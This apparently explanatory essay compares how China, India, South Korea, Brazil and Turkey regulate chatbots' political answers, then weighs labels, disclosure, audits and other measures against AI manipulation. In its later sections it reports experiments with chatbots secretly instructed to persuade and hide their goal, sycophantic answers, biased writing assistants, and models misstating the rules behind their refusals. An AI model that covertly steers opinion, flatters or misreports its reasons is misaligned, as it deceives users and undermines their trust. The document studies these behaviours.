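The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Their stated aims include protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", twelve official slogans that include patriotism, freedom and democracy. It also prohibits "fake and harmful information" and content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability.

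The measures hold a company responsible for its chatbot's answers as the producer of that content. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. It must also report people who use the chatbot for illegal activities. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the government. If a foreign service breaks the rules, officials can use "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

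A national standard turns these duties into numbers. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba's cloud division, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it. It lists 31 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to infringing copyright, and describes three banks of test questions:

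| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample per test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

In a sample of 300, a model would fail if it answered more than 15 of the questions it should refuse, or refused more than 15 of those it should answer. Companies should update all three banks at least monthly, and keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that they update weekly.

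The limit on refusals looks like a protection for free expression, but it gives developers a strong incentive to teach their models approved answers on political subjects. The standard tells models to refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to produce illegal content, and to answer everything else. The questions a model should not refuse must include at least 20 on each of several subjects, among them China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't pass by teaching its model to decline every question about the political system, and an answer on these subjects that harms the national image counts as a risk. This may help explain why both DeepSeek models in the Oversight Board's test always answered a question about protesting against Chinese authorities, and always advised against it.

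The standard is less binding than its precise figures make it seem. The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the two refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. CSET, which translated the document, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely. Still, the standard supports the filing process, and few companies would want to explain to a regulator why their model missed the recommended scores.

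The most visible effect is that DeepSeek and Qwen refuse some questions on topics sensitive in China, including when users in other countries ask them. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues recorded these refusals before the standard took effect, but the standard developed from technical guidance issued in February 2024, so companies had long known roughly what officials wanted.

China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the three-part test is a benchmark here, not a binding rule. The content duties would fail it because nobody can tell in advance what harms the nation's image, and protecting that image from criticism is not a legitimate aim under the treaty. A user in Shanghai who asks whether the law should ban hate speech ought to get an answer under the standard, but is unlikely to get a post arguing that China uses its own speech laws to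 punish dissent.

### Manipulation and opinion in the same Chinese rules

China's earlier rules focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection. According to IAPP's *China's new AI rules*, they gave little guidance on chatbots that act like people, even as companion apps raised concerns about emotional dependence and manipulation. Five government bodies issued rules for such services in April 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that the final version took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants unless these provide such interaction.

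Article 8 bars a service from pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. It also bars emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. The second rule resembles the EU's ban, which also links a technique to a bad decision and to harm, but the Chinese version doesn't require the harm to be significant.

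The same article bans content that violates core socialist values, spreads rumours or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for challenging its account of history. An app can break these content rules without manipulating anyone, for example by giving a user accurate facts about the killings in Beijing in 1989. The manipulation rules could apply to a companion app that told a lonely man that only it understood him, whatever his politics.

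The rules also forbid companies from making control of users' psychology a goal of the service, but require their training data to conform to socialist values. A company must therefore steer users towards official opinion while avoiding steering them for its own benefit. The combination is deliberate, as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, lists national security, the public interest and citizens' rights together as the purposes of the rules.

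Some Chinese scholars see this approach as more protective than the American one. Xin Yanyan (辛艳艳, 2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared a draft of the rules with laws in New York and California. She argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide what relationship to have with it and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese law recognizes that users are vulnerable and calls for designers to build values into the product. Users' vulnerability is a good reason to restrict flattery, but it doesn't follow that the state should choose what they believe about history.

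Several of the practical duties would pass the three-part test fairly easily. Services must remind users every two hours how long they have been chatting, and must let them leave without prolonging the conversation. Fines are modest, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) in serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. Officials can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is probably the greater threat.

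### India: a minister, an answer and an advisory

India has no dedicated AI law, so officials apply older laws to chatbots. The Information Technology Act of 2000 protects online services from liability for what their users post if the services follow government rules on unlawful content. Like its European equivalent, this protection is poorly suited to chatbots, but companies still have reason to worry about losing it.

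In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of policies that some experts described as fascist. Screenshots showed that its answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky were much more evasive. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, said the answer about Modi directly violated India's IT rules and several provisions of criminal law. Google said that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini might be unreliable on political topics.

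The complaint about unequal treatment was fair, because a chatbot that reports accusations against one leader should do the same for others. But Gemini had attributed the accusation to critics who had in fact made it, and newspapers routinely print such sentences. When a minister calls such a sentence a crime, he gives companies a reason to keep their chatbots from discussing the leader he serves at all.

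On 1 March, a few weeks before a general election, India's technology ministry issued an advisory to platforms. The ministry told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "unreliable" or insufficiently tested models to the Indian public, and to ensure that their systems didn't permit bias or threaten the electoral process. Entrepreneurs objected strongly. Chandrasekhar said start-ups were exempt, and on 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement but still asked for labels warning that answers might be wrong.

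Google announced in the same month that Gemini would restrict answers about the Indian election. During the campaign, the chatbot sent Indian users to Google Search when they asked about politicians. Google had already promised similar limits for elections worldwide, so the dispute can't be the whole explanation.

The first advisory fails the first step of the three-part test because no statute clearly gave the ministry power to license models. Its aim of protecting elections was legitimate, but requiring advance permission for any unreliable model was far too broad, since every language model is unreliable to some degree. The advisory lasted only two weeks but may have had more influence than many statutes.

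India has since made binding rules, mainly about deepfakes. Amendments that took effect in February 2026 require labels on realistic synthetic images, video and audio. They also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after an official order. The labelling rule doesn't cover ordinary text answers. Labels are a mild restriction, but three hours leaves a company little time to question whether an order is lawful. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues had already warned that India's system risks the removal of lawful speech and selective enforcement.

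### South Korea: a light AI law and heavy defamation law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, aims to protect people's rights and dignity while supporting the industry. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, and on models trained with very large amounts of computing power. An ordinary political answer from a chatbot is not in itself a high-impact use. The Act's clearest effect on such answers is that companies must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and must label its output. Fines can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), though the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. The notice and labelling duties are clear and do not regulate the answer's content, so they pass the three-part test fairly easily.

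South Korea's defamation law is a more serious threat to expression. Under the Criminal Act, a person can commit defamation by publicly stating something true. The law excuses true statements made solely in the public interest, and the Constitutional Court narrowly upheld the offence in 2021. A user who publishes a chatbot-written post about a local politician's old drink-driving conviction could be prosecuted even if the post is accurate, unless the prosecutor accepts that the user acted solely in the public interest. A developer that wants to avoid such cases could train its model to say less about named people.

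Protecting reputations is a legitimate aim under the three-part test, and the offence is reasonably clear, but it fails the necessity requirement. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2011 that criminal defamation laws should allow truth as a defence and that prison is never an appropriate penalty. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues conclude that strict use of these laws has curtailed online speech, including AI-generated content.

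Election law also bans realistic deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. The ban is meant to stop voters from being fooled. It covers synthetic sound, images and video, so someone could still ask a chatbot for a written post supporting a candidate. But it also applies to deepfakes labelled as such, which is hard to call necessary when the label removes most of the deception.

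### Brazil: no voting advice, even on request

Brazil's main AI bill would create a general system of risk-based regulation. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which was still discussing it when Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues published their study in October 2025. They note that the bill includes freedom of expression among its guiding principles but that critics consider its definitions vague.

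The electoral court moved faster. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which the judges approved unanimously on 2 March, bars companies from letting their AI systems do the following, even when a user asks:

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties;
- give opinions, state an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly.

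It also bans sexual images of candidates and election advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, said the ban on recommendations was meant to stop algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. He contrasted online campaigning with leaflets and meetings in the "real world", which he considered immune to algorithms and manipulation. The resolution still broadly protects voters' online speech, which the court may limit only if it damages a candidate's honour or image, or spreads claims known to be false. Voters may therefore recommend a candidate online, which chatbots may not do even when a user asks.

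Six months before the October election, chatbots still answered questions such as who the best candidate was, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). ITS Rio, a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, tested chatbots more systematically for *Boca de IA* (2026). It put about a dozen questions to seven chatbots in March, before the rule applied, and again in May. The table gives the share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates.

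| Chatbot | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

The average rose from 66% to 78%, the opposite of what the court wanted. But the whole increase came from Meta AI, which had blocked electoral questions in March and switched to a new model in April. Without Meta AI, the average fell from 77% to 74%. With so few questions, one changed answer moves a chatbot's score by about nine points, so the test gives no good evidence that the rule had any effect.

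With no settled case law to follow, ITS Rio also interpreted the ban strictly, treating any ranking as forbidden, whatever the criterion. On that reading, a chatbot that declines to name the best candidate but lists the contenders by their poll standing still breaks the rule. A user who asked for an overview might never learn that some candidates were running, because the chatbots rarely mentioned those with little support in the polls. But a rule that forbids listing candidates in order of support would also forbid much ordinary election news.

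Under the MPF's *Acordo de Cooperação Técnica* (2026), a cooperation agreement, federal prosecutors are to analyse reports from the chatbot monitoring project and contact companies that have broken the rules. This contact appears to be the first step in enforcement.

Protecting voters' free choice is plainly a legitimate aim, but the resolution has trouble with the other two parts of the three-part test. The court relied on a 1997 elections law that lets it issue instructions for carrying out the statute "without restricting rights". Nunes Marques left those words out when he quoted the provision in his vote. The ban on indirectly favouring or disfavouring a candidate is also vague. If a chatbot accurately says that a candidate voted for a hate speech bill, the answer will help or hurt that candidate depending on who reads it.

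Whether the ban is necessary is more debatable. The Dutch test shows that chatbots' voting advice can be bad enough to justify some action. But users who ask for a recommendation know they are getting one. The court could have required chatbots to explain how they matched a voter with a party, or banned only secret and paid recommendations. As written, the ban would also cover a carefully designed AI tool that compared a voter's opinions with party programmes.

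### Turkey: blocking after the fact

In July 2025, Grok produced vulgar replies about Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and a court ordered the blocking of about 50 posts, according to Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish law professor who tracks internet censorship. The order was based on the country's internet law, Law No. 5651, which allows blocking to protect public order, the stated aim in this case. Insulting the president is a separate crime punishable by up to four years in prison.

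The order blocked particular Grok replies in Turkey but didn't set rules for what Grok would say next. Blocking individual replies was possible only because Grok posts them publicly on X, where each post has its own address. A private conversation with ChatGPT has no public page to block, so a court that objected to one would have to block the whole service or put pressure on the company. Turkey has blocked a whole service before. It blocked all of Wikipedia in 2017 and restored access in January 2020, after the Constitutional Court ruled that the ban violated freedom of expression.

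The blocking had a basis in law, and public order is a legitimate aim, but nobody showed that a chatbot's rude replies threatened it. The offence behind the case is also suspect, because the European Court of Human Rights held in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021) that giving a head of state special protection from insult was incompatible with the European Convention. Some of the replies were probably abusive enough to justify a civil claim by an ordinary person, and Turkey could have left Erdoğan to bring one.

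The threat of prosecution may matter more than the blocked posts. A company that wants to stay available in Turkey has an obvious reason to be careful about Erdoğan, though the Oversight Board's test can't show whether Turkish law caused Claude's refusals to criticise him.

### What a single country score hides

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, ranked six legal systems by how well they protect expression in generative AI. The United States scored highest (93.8%), followed by the EU (91.3%), Brazil (85.8%), South Korea (70.0%), India (58.5%) and China (12.0%). Turkey was not included. The think tank chose the six partly for their importance in AI and partly for variety in geography, population and political freedom. Outside experts wrote the chapters on Brazil, South Korea, India and China, and its own staff wrote those on the United States and the EU.

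Each chapter covers general free speech standards, AI laws, defamation, explicit content, hate speech, elections, copyright and measures that support expression, such as teaching people about AI. The shared headings make the countries easier to compare. The extremes of the ranking are convincing, because it is hard to imagine a sensible method that would rank China above Brazil.

The middle of the ranking means much less, because one percentage combines very different things. A total score lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, but a generous copyright exception doesn't help someone who faces prosecution for a true statement. How far apart Brazil and South Korea should score depends on the relative weight given to defamation and election law, and reasonable people could choose different weights.

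The scores also become outdated quickly. Brazil's 85.8% score came five months before the electoral court banned voting advice. The scores also mostly describe law, which companies may ignore or anticipate. Most of the chatbots in ITS Rio's test kept ranking Brazilian candidates despite a binding rule, while Google responded quickly to only a complaint from a minister about Gemini.

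## Which limits on manipulation restrict expression least

Under the three-part test, a government can't justify a restriction on expression if a milder measure would achieve the same aim. The choice between measures therefore depends on how much manipulation each prevents and how much lawful expression it restricts. Experiments have measured how well labels and warnings work, but the evidence on most other measures is indirect.

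| Measure | What it could prevent | Lawful expression it costs | Evidence on whether it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users they are talking to AI | Mistaking a machine for a person | Almost none | Little or no effect on persuasion |
| Disclosing steering | Hidden instructions to favour a side | Little, if the notice is factual | Halved persuasion in a British experiment |
| Explaining refusals | Refusals that hide a position | None | The Oversight Board recommends it but didn't test it |
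| Requiring balance | One-sided answers to open questions | High if it covers advocacy that users request | Users accept balanced answers, which isn't proof of less manipulation |
| Requiring accuracy | False claims | High if officials decide what is true | Weak, since false claims don't seem to add persuasive power |
| Barring covert or mass campaigns | Fake supporters and secret sponsors | Low for bans on deceit, higher for limits on volume | Indirect |
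| Letting users choose a viewpoint | Slants that users don't want | None | Indirect |
| Outside audits | Slants that no single user can see | Almost none | Indirect |
| Competition | Slants that users notice and dislike | None | Mixed |

### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. A company can comply by adding a line of text, but this disclosure seems to reduce persuasion very little.

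In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, yet their opinions moved only 0.11 points more than those of people who saw no label. The plausible range for that difference runs from −1.73 to 1.96 points, so the label could still have a small effect. The word "expert" may also have given the AI credibility that a plainer label wouldn't have.

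Labels did matter in some earlier experiments. In one described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to AI instead of a human. But people can rate an argument lower and still be influenced by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that disclosure often changes how people evaluate AI-generated content more readily than it changes what they select or share.

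A notice about the chatbot's goal works much better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

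Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 when participants saw the chatbot's instructions. The label probably failed to reduce this effect because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to AI. Those who saw the instructions argued back more, thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties against it. An honest campaign might face less of this backlash, because these participants had learned that the chatbot was told to hide its purpose.

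A warning can also work without revealing anything about a particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which chatbots tried to change the views of 3,208 Americans on housing or another political topic. Some participants first read a short warning that companies' models can serve aims other than accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side. Warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% (plausible range 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

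A general warning is easy to add, and nobody has to find a hidden instruction before using it. But every chatbot in those experiments was set up to persuade, whereas on the market the same warning would also appear above honest answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, suggests that the warning could make those answers less persuasive. Some of the 2,144 participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. The strongest version of this message weakened the correction by 28%. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, 22% abandoned it completely after reading that version, compared with 34% of those who saw no message.

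A warning on every chatbot could make people more resistant to good information as well as to manipulation. A notice only on chatbots with political instructions would avoid much of the resistance to good information.

Software could also warn users during a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, an added interface highlighted manipulative wording, named tactics such as flattery and explained what the chatbot's objective might be. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that objective than those of people without the interface. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how often the tool would wrongly flag an honest one. The tool restricts nobody if people choose to install it. If a law required such warnings,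 officials would have to approve a list of suspect rhetoric, which might include the emotional appeals common in ordinary political speeches.

These experiments also do not show how long the protection lasts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that a notice may lose some of its effect as people get used to seeing it.

### Explaining refusals and publishing instructions

The Oversight Board recommends that companies tell users when a law, a company policy, a formal government request or informal government pressure has blocked or influenced an answer. The notice should name the restriction and the jurisdiction it comes from. The Board also wants companies to publish:

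- how they respond to government requests that affect a model's answers, from training until after release;
- what they do when a government's demands conflict with human rights law.

The Board had already made a similar recommendation about social media. In 2024, Meta introduced notices telling users why it had removed their posts, including when a government had requested the removal.

An honest notice is harder to write for a chatbot's refusal than for a removed post. A company that removes a post can record its reason, but a model may refuse because of something it learned in training, and nobody at the company may know why. The model's own explanation isn't reliable either, since the Board found that models cited rules they didn't apply consistently. A company can explain a block by a filter or a written policy, but for other refusals it may only be able to say that the chatbot declined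 and that no company rule forbids the request. Even that would help a user who had been told that the chatbot never criticises politicians. The Board also recommends checking for this problem throughout development, which could prevent some refusals that no notice could explain.

In their comments to the Federal Trade Commission, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggest three kinds of factual disclosure as alternatives to the agency's theory of deception. One is a model card, a standard summary of technical information, like a nutrition label. Another is publication of the system prompt, and they cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some transparency of this kind. The third is publication of scores on standard tests, though they think it is too early to require this because many tests don't measure what they are supposed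 to. For now, companies could use test results to back up claims they already make, such as that a chatbot is politically balanced.

The groups acknowledge that American law on compulsory disclosure is unsettled. Publishing a prompt also works only if the published version is complete, and Grok's apparently wasn't.

### Balance, accuracy and campaigns

Developers can offer balanced answers by default without displeasing many users. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected answers to political questions from five leading models. Some answers argued for one side, and others gave each side a short paragraph. Participants' approval of the balanced answers was less than 10% lower on average than their approval of the one-sided ones. People who strongly disagreed about an issue often agreed on which answers were good.

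Companies can satisfy most users without a legal duty of balance, which weakens the case for imposing one. But users' approval doesn't show that an answer is free of manipulation.

A duty of accuracy would improve what people learn, but might not make chatbots much less persuasive. It would also require officials to decide what is true. The three groups point to *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that a general government interest in truthful discourse is enough to justify restricting speech. Laws on fraud and defamation already cover many of the false statements that harm someone in particular.

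Bans on covert campaigns can target deceit. A law could forbid using software to pose as hundreds of separate voters, or forbid a party from secretly paying for a chatbot's slant, and officials could enforce it without judging the political message. The law would need to define "covert" carefully, because people often have good reasons to speak anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out unsigned leaflets about a school tax.

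Limits on volume restrict more expression than a ban on covert campaigns does. A limit that stopped someone from deceiving people with five hundred messages under five hundred invented names would also stop a campaign from sending five hundred messages under its own name. The persuasion experiments can't show how much manipulation a ban on covert campaigns would prevent, because they mostly measured conversations that researchers had arranged.

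### Audits, choice and competition

Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. An auditor could send the same questions every week and look for answers that have become more political. A general lean to the left or right would be easier to find than an instruction about one policy, because it would affect more answers.

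Audits restrict almost no expression if the auditor only publishes the results. If a government punished companies for poor scores, the audit would become a balance requirement and have the same problems.

Letting users choose a chatbot's viewpoint restricts nobody's expression. A user who wants a libertarian or socialist chatbot can have one, and will know what to expect from it if the company describes each option honestly. However, this does nothing to lead users to consider other viewpoints.

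Competition discourages a slant only if users notice it, have a better alternative, and switch. In the eight-week experiment with a secretly instructed chatbot, users became slightly less willing to recommend it, but they sent about as many messages as other participants. The researchers paid them to keep using it, so real customers might have left sooner.

### Case one: a ban on one-sided political arguments

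Suppose a law forbids chatbots to write one-sided political arguments, even on request. A user who wanted a post supporting a hate speech ban would get a refusal or a survey of both sides. The three-part test would apply as follows:

1. **Is the law clear?** It would have to define "political" and "one-sided". A list of topics would help, although campaigners constantly turn new subjects into political ones.
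2. **Is the aim legitimate?** Protecting voters from deception is a legitimate aim, but protecting them from arguments that might convince them is not.
3. **Would the ban serve that aim?** It would do so only poorly. The user who requested the post knows that it is one-sided. Its readers might be deceived if fake accounts spread it, but the ban would also stop people from signing and publishing posts they believed in. Determined manipulators could run a freely available model on their own computers.
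4. **Would a milder measure work?** A ban on fake accounts deals with the deception directly. When a campaign uses a chatbot to talk to voters, a notice about its aim can halve its effect and still let them hear the argument.
5. **Is the cost proportionate?** The ban restricts political speech, which has especially strong protection. It would be hardest on people who write badly or are working in a second language, while established parties would still have speechwriters.

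The ban clearly fails the necessity requirement. A defender could argue that chatbots persuade people more effectively than human experts do, so older rules for human advocates no longer suffice. That argument supports controls on deception and automated campaigns, but it doesn't justify stopping a person from getting help with a single post.

### Case two: a duty to disclose political instructions

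Suppose a company must tell users if it has instructed its chatbot to favour or oppose a party, candidate or position on legislation. The notice must quote the instruction and appear when a conversation turns to that subject.

The hard part of the definition is deciding which instructions count. "Argue against hate speech bans" clearly counts, but "follow the scientific consensus on climate change" might count under one government and not under another. Officials could avoid this judgment by making companies publish the whole system prompt, but few users would read it. A workable law could require companies to publish the whole prompt, but require a notice in the conversation only when an instruction names a party or candidate or tells the chatbot which side of a bill to support.

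Disclosure has a legitimate aim, because people need to know whose interests a source serves to judge it for themselves. There is good evidence that disclosure serves this aim, but the British experiment tested a chatbot's position, method and concealment together, so a notice about the position alone might do less.

None of the milder measures is an adequate substitute. AI labels had no clear effect on persuasion. A general warning worked about as well as one naming the chatbot's side, but it would also burden honest chatbots. Audits can find a slant only after it has appeared, and companies with a slant to hide are the least likely to disclose it voluntarily.

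A disclosure requirement restricts expression fairly little. The company may keep its instruction and defend it in public, and a civil liberties group that already advertises its chatbot's viewpoint would have little more to disclose. Some unpopular groups might lose users, as the reaction to the campaign in the experiment suggests. Commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold an instruction that expresses a political preference.

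A duty of this kind could pass the three-part test if the notice only quoted the instruction and officials couldn't add their own description. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company could give a misleading account of its purpose, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Even then, the duty would not cover a slant that came from training examples or human raters, and a company might introduce its preferences that way to avoid the notice.

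### What the user asked for and what the user doesn't know

The chatbots in these two cases might write the same paragraph against a hate speech ban. But one user asked for an argument against the ban, and so can allow for the slant and ask for the opposing case. The other asked a question and believes the reply is a fair answer, so they don't know there is a slant to allow for.

Disclosure can do much to limit manipulation with little restriction on expression, because it lets users take a chatbot's slant into account without anyone having to remove an argument.

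People can still be persuaded by a chatbot when they know it is taking a side. Velez and colleagues found that people easily recognised the openly argumentative chatbot as an attempt to persuade them, yet it changed opinions far more than the hidden hints did. The case for allowing requested arguments therefore has to rest on the user having chosen to hear them, not on the arguments being weak. People who later read a post without knowing where it came from haven't made that choice, so rules against fake accounts are still useful.

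Flattery doesn't fit the distinction well, because the user hasn't asked for it but there may be no secret instruction to disclose. The Transmitter reports experiments in which people trusted sycophantic answers more, were more likely to return to them and often called the models "objective" or "fair", so competition could make flattery worse. Developers can train models to flatter less without removing any political argument, and outside testers can check for flattery by asking the same question about a ban twice, once as a supporter and once as an opponent.

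**Default framing** is harder to deal with. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to favour one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings against this kind of influence in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two experiments with 2,582 people, an assistant offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences on topics such as the death penalty. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice the bias. Warning them before or after they wrote didn't reduce this shift.

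These users had asked for help with writing, not for a political stance, but they could see each suggestion and reject it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. The people it studied accepted only ideas they agreed with, but their opinionated writing assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Warnings may work better in conversation because people can argue with a chatbot, whereas someone who completes a suggested sentence is helping to make its argument. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that the suggestions had less influence when people only read them as static text.

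If warnings don't work, a stricter measure is easier to justify as necessary. One such measure would require writing assistants to leave sentence suggestions off until the user turns them on. This rule would treat every viewpoint alike and would be much less intrusive than a rule about which suggestions are politically acceptable.

The distinction also does little to help users who never ask for the other side. Someone might request a new post against hate speech bans every week and never see a good argument for such bans, even though the chatbot hides nothing and always gives them what they wanted. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) suggests that some unexpected disagreement could help. It tested chatbots that defied American partisans' expectations, either by disagreeing with them while representing their own party or by agreeing with them while representing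 the opposing one.

A law that forced such conversations on people would override their choice of what to hear. A chatbot could instead finish the requested post and offer, in one line, to present the strongest opposing case. Some users would always decline, and a government that respects freedom of opinion has to let them.
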